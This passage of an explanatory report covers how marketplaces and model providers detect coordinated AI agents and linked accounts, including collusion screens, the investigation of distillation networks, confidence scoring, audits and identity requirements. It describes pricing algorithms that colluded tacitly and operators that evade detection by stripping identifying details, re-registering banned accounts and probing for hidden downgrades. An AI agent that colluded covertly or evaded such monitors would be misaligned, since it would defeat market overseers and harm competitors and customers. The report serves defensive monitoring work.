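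Prices and bids are much easier to obtain. Regulators already use market screens, which are statistical tests for patterns that competition would rarely produce. Idowu and colleagues describe screens in electricity markets that flag unusually similar prices and suppliers that withhold capacity together. In public procurement, screens measure the spread of bids and check whether companies take turns winning. Some can detect a cartel even when only a few of the bidders belong to it, and some have worked outside the country their training data came from.

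Suppose four equally strong bidders win 12 contracts in the same repeating order. If each contract were equally likely to go to any of them, this pattern would occur about 1.4 times in a million. But a company that has just won a contract may be too busy to bid low for the next one, which also produces turn-taking. An agent that has used up its budget would behave similarly, so a screen for coordination should compare the suspected agents with independent agents under similar limits.

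Screens matter most when agents collude without communicating, because there are no messages to find. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where profit margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by about 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no way to communicate with one another. A marketplace operator could pause trading when agents raise prices together, but would first have to rule out a shared cause such as rising costs.

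### How model providers link accounts

Companies that sell access to AI models have the most practical experience of linking accounts by combining evidence. They look for distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Distillation is a standard technique, but some providers forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million answers from its Claude models. That averages about 670 answers per account, so many of the accounts could have looked ordinary individually. A single request could look ordinary too. One typical prompt asked the model to act as an expert data analyst, and the pattern became clear only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

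Anthropic linked the accounts using IP addresses, request metadata, and information from other companies that had seen the same activity. Accounts it attributes to DeepSeek had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. For Moonshot, request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

Many of the accounts belonged to resellers, and one reseller's network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Shared payments and addresses can show that accounts belong to the same reseller, but not that they have the same user. To separate a laboratory's requests from everyone else's, a provider also needs to examine the content and technical details of the requests.

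When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. This timing is weak evidence of coordination, since many independent customers also switch when a new model comes out. Accounts changing their behavior together after a restriction that affected only some of them would be stronger evidence. Stanley considers this joint adjustment the strongest sign of central control, because it is hard for an operator to avoid while still pursuing its goal.

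In September 2026, three US security agencies published an advisory that accused six Chinese companies of distillation. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies advise providers to compare what each account pays with how much it uses, watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and look for related timing across groups of accounts. They also describe companies that automatically remove identifying details from their requests, so some of the signals that worked for Anthropic may stop working.

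These accounts describe how providers investigate but not how often their conclusions are wrong. Anthropic does not publish a false-positive rate, and outsiders cannot check the evidence behind its accusations against competitors. The Associated Press (2026) reports that China disputed the US claims.

### From signals to a response

Stanley proposes a monitoring system that groups related events, gives each group a confidence score, and responds in proportion to the score. The system updates the score as new evidence arrives. It could be used, for example, in a marketplace with 10,000 agents.

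The marketplace first links pairs of agents that are unusually alike compared with others that use the same model and do similar work. Suppose this produces 200 candidate groups, and reviewers investigate a random sample and find that about one in 20 is coordinated. Each group then starts with odds of 1 to 19 of being coordinated.

The marketplace then checks signals it did not use to form the groups. Suppose 60% of coordinated groups share payment details but 6% of other candidate groups do, which is a likelihood ratio of 10. Suppose also that 40% of coordinated groups change their behavior together after the marketplace restricts one member, compared with 2% of the others, a ratio of 20.

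| Evidence | Odds | Probability | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual similarity only | 1 : 19 | 5% | Keep watching |
| Payment details also match | 10 : 19 | 34% | Challenge |
| Both signals, if independent | 200 : 19 | 91% | Suspend |
| Both signals, if they have one cause | 20 : 19 | 51% | Slow |

The last row could apply if all the agents used the same reseller, which pays for them and moves them when it runs into a restriction. The marketplace should therefore check for such a cause before suspending anyone. If payment details don't match, the probability falls from 5% to about 2%.

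The thresholds depend on the cost of mistakes. If *C* is the harm that a response does to an innocent group and *B* is the harm it prevents when the group is coordinated, the response is worthwhile when the probability is above

*C* / (*B* + *C*)

The harm a response does to an innocent group and the harm it prevents when a group is coordinated should both be measured relative to the next milder response. For example, if challenging an innocent group does one-ninth as much harm as challenging a coordinated group prevents, a challenge is justified once the probability of coordination exceeds 10%. If the two harms are equal for slowing a group down, the threshold is 50%. If suspending an innocent group does nine times as much harm as suspending a coordinated group prevents, the threshold is 90%.

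A challenge could mean asking the agents' owners to confirm who they are or to explain the shared activity. Slowing could mean delaying large payments or limiting how often the agents deal with one another. Both are easy to reverse. Human reviewers should start with the groups that have the highest scores and the most at stake, much as Tuenti's staff used SybilRank's list. They should also check each member separately, because a single weak link may have placed an innocent agent in a guilty group.

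Mild responses do not always work. In Kaur and colleagues' auctions, telling selected cartel members to follow the rules reduced their low bids by only two percentage points, while a general instruction to every bidder reduced them by 29.5 points.

The US agencies recommend giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. Telling them would help them get around the restriction. But SecureWorld points out that a provider may mistake a large business customer for a distiller, and a customer who doesn't know about the downgrade can't appeal. The provider would also receive fewer complaints and might wrongly conclude that it makes few mistakes. Distillers may also discover the downgrade, since eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that some of the accused companies tested whether providers had changed their models' behavior.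 If providers use hidden downgrades at all, they should keep them short and have someone outside the detection team review each one.

### Testing over time and auditing errors

A monitor that works this month may fail after the next software update. To test for this, an operator can set the monitor's thresholds using data up to a certain date, then measure its errors on later months without adjusting it. The later data should include coordinated groups and model versions that were absent from the earlier data.

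Operators can learn little from past cases about what the monitor misses, but random audits can help. If reviewers thoroughly investigate 300 randomly chosen agents that the monitor did not flag and find no coordination, the operator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unflagged agents are coordinated. In a marketplace of 10,000 agents, almost 100 could still be coordinated, enough to form several groups. The estimate also assumes that reviewers would recognize a coordinated agent if they investigated it thoroughly. Idowu and colleagues add that random audits make it harder for agents to learn when to behave well.

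Reviewers should not know which cases the monitor flagged, since a high score may influence their judgment. Including groups with low scores in the review would show whether reviewers find "coordination" there too. The operator should also report errors separately for different kinds of owners and tasks, since errors may be concentrated in a few communities, as they were in *TeleTwin*.

Stanley suggests borrowing measures from teams that fight fraud, such as how quickly the company notices a coordinated attack and how often it disrupts one without harming legitimate users. Unlike accuracy alone, these measures show whether monitoring is useful, since a monitor can identify a group correctly but too late, after the group has emptied an account.

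### Requiring agents to have an identity

Detection would be easier if every agent had a lasting identity linked to an accountable owner. A platform could then look at the combined behavior of all the agents that one person or company controls. If an owner's 88 agents supported a post, the platform would count them as one source of support without having to prove that they coordinated.

Penalties and reputations also depend on lasting identities, because an operator can copy an agent, change it slightly and bring it back under a new name with almost no effort. Anthropic reports that when it bans an account in a reseller's network, a new one takes its place. Reid and colleagues note that reputation systems have the same weakness, because an agent with a bad record can return with a clean one. Each identity should therefore be linked to the owner as well as the agent, so that a new copy inherits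 the owner's record.

Idowu and colleagues also suggest the opposite measure of giving agents changing pseudonyms so that they cannot recognize and reward their partners. A platform can use both measures if it knows who owns each agent but other agents do not. Privacy is a harder problem, since some people have good reasons to hide their identity from a platform. Reid and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let an agent prove one fact, such as that it has enough money, without revealing anything else. Similar methods might let an agent prove, without naming its owner, that the owner is a real person who has not exceeded a limit on agents.

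Identity checks would not stop an operator that pays real people to register agents for it, but they would make each additional identity more expensive, which matters most to operators that need thousands. Two companies whose properly registered agents fix prices together would pass every identity check, so a marketplace would still need to monitor how agents behave.
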